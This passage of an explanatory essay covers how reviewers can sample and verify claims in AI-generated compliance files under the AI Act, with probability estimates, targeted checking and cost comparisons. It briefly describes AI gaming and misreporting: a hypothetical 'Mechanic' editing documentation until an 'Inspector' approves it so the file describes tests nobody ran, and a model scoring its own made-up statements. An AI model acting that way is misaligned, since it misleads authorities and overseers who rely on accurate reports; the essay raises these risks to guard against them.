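P(no false claims, given a clean sample) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the chance that the file was sound before the check, and q is the chance that a bad file passes. Suppose half of all such files have no false claims and the other half have 8 each. After 50 checks that find no false claims, the chance that the file is sound rises from 50% to 75%, and after 125 it is about 95%.

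A fixed number of checks is less informative for a longer file. If a language model pads the file to 800 claims and the same 8 are false, 50 checks will miss all of them about 60% of the time, and finding no errors raises the chance that the file is sound to only 63%. Bańka and Chudziak found the same pattern when they built test documents from claims already labelled as supported or unsupported. With two bad claims per document and five checks, 22% of the unreliable documents with 10 claims passed, compared with 88% of those with 80 claims.

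These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every false claim they check. Ali and colleagues suspect that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the errors in fluent drafts with citations, though they haven't tested this. At 70%, a reviewer who checked 125 claims would miss all 8 false ones about 14% of the time. The reviewer also doesn't know in advance how many claims are false. If there is only one, a random sample of 125 claims will leave it out 69% of the time.

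### Where to look, and what sampling can't find

Random sampling gives every claim the same chance of being checked, but errors tend to cluster, as they did in the sections on intended users and ethics in the rearranged model cards.

Suppose that 100 of the 400 claims concern intended users, risks and oversight, and that these include 6 of the 8 false claims. If the reviewer checks 40 of those 100 claims and 10 of the other 300, the chance of missing every false claim is about 4%. These 50 checks are slightly more likely to catch a false claim than 125 checks spread evenly over the file.

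This only works if the reviewer is right about where the errors are. If all 8 errors were among the other 300 claims, the 10 checks there would miss all of them 76% of the time. It therefore makes sense to keep some random checks in every section and move more checks to any section where a false claim turns up.

The reviewer should also consider how much harm an error could do. A wrong software version in a list of packages may not matter much, but a false claim that the tool passed its age-bias test could deprive thousands of people of a fair chance at a job. If 20 claims are that important, the reviewer should check all 20 and sample the rest. The reviewer should choose the sample after the provider finalises the file. Otherwise, the provider could take extra care with those claims alone.

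Checking a sample of claims can't reveal what the provider left out. If the provider never mentioned a failed age-bias test, the test won't be among the 400 claims, so the reviewer has to look for it in the log of all test runs. The provider can't quietly remove the failed run if the log exposes deletions. But if an engineer ran the test on a laptop that wasn't connected to the log, only an interview is likely to reveal it.

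### Does checking use up the savings?

Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that providers will have to automate compliance because AI systems change so often that a system may be different by the time people finish assessing it. They cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system, or up to 17% of a system's total cost. These figures cover all compliance work, so automating the documentation would save only part of that money.

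Marino and Lane propose two programs that run throughout a system's life. The "Inspector" looks for breaches of the law, and the "Mechanic" repairs them by editing the code, data, model or documentation. If the Mechanic can edit the documentation until the Inspector approves it, the documentation might describe a test that nobody ran. Marino and Lane recognise part of this problem. They want the Inspector to use verified information, but say that verifying outside suppliers' information without direct access is an open problem. They also concede that needing a person to test or deploy the repaired system "nibbles away" at the gain in speed.

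*Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) estimates that having software check every document, instead of a sample, would save more than 94% of the cost of manual review. It puts the manual cost at $127,500 a year for 500 documents a quarter, with three auditors each spending 15 minutes on every document. With one auditor per document, the estimated saving is still over 80%. These figures are based on assumptions, not measured costs. Software can also only do such checks when it has something reliable to compare the document with.

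Critics reply that AI makes documents easier to write but not easier to check. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that where checking is mandatory, as in law, it takes up most of the time once AI has reduced the work of drafting. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) adds that an author writes a document once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to repeat the checking. For an AI Act file, those readers could include the provider's reviewers, an authority and another company that builds on the system. Good links to evidence would save all of them time.

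*VEX-Bench* (2026) found that, with the cheapest models, a misinformation article cost about 0.1 cents to generate and more than 20 cents for an AI agent to fact-check. The gap is large, but 20 cents is still very little. The agent relied on web searches, which wouldn't find a provider's internal test reports.

The bank in Ali and colleagues' pilot also used AI to rewrite some internal procedures. Staff estimated that rewriting one by hand would take 27.4 hours on average. Bringing an AI draft up to standard took an estimated 10.6 hours with the first version of the software and 2.9 with the second. For the seven documents that the second version rewrote, the estimated saving was about 22 hours each. Nobody timed the work or graded the drafts' accuracy. Ali and colleagues warn that the harm from a draft that omitted a regulatory step without flagging it could outweigh the savings.

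If a provider saved 22 hours by generating the hypothetical file of 400 claims, it could check 125 of them and still save about 12 hours. Checking all 400 would take 33 hours, 11 more than it saved. These figures somewhat overstate the time lost to checking, because a file written by people needs checking too, although an engineer who ran a test already knows whether the sentence about it is true.

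A provider might avoid these checks by proving that its drafting tool is reliable, much as avionics companies qualify their tools. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) estimates the work this would take, using the 3/n rule from the avionics section. To show that no more than one claim in 1,000 is false, the provider would need 3,000 checks without an error, which would take 250 hours, and probably the same again for each new model.

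Marino and Lane are right that people can't keep every hash and test result current by hand, and software can update these at each release with little effort. The critics' argument is stronger for prose, where a person has to compare the meaning of a sentence with its evidence. The chatbot audit described earlier fits both views, since automation saved most of the time but human review took most of the remaining time.

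### Who should do which part?

The easiest reliable approach is probably to have software fill in as much of the file as it can from evidence records and to keep the generated prose short.

| Part of the file | Software can produce | A language model may draft | A named person must decide and sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Hashes, versions and row counts | A description based on notes from the people who collected the data | What each column means and whether the data suit the people affected |
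| Tests | Results, dates and the model version | A summary that links to each result | The metric and threshold before the test, and what the result shows |
| Risks | Tables of links between risks, controls and tests | Possible hazards and objections | Whether the controls work and the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Human oversight | Logs of reviews and overrides | Instructions for the overseers | Whether oversight is good enough, based on tests with inserted errors |
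| Updates | A list of what has changed | Revised wording | Whether the change calls for new tests or a new assessment |

A language model shouldn't approve its own work. In another part of the bank's pilot, the original plan was for the model to score its own made-up statements. The team noticed the problem when it wrote down its acceptance criteria, and under the new rules the model's assessment of its own work doesn't count towards approval.

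The person who signs needs enough time, knowledge and authority to refuse. The provider can be fined for giving an authority misleading information, so it has a reason to record what the signature covers. A reviewer learns very little from "Approved by the head of compliance." A more useful entry would state that the signatory compared 125 of the 400 claims with their evidence, including all 20 about bias and oversight, and found two false. It would also state that the signatory had the sections containing the false claims rechecked in full and watched an engineer rerun the age test on the version now on sale.
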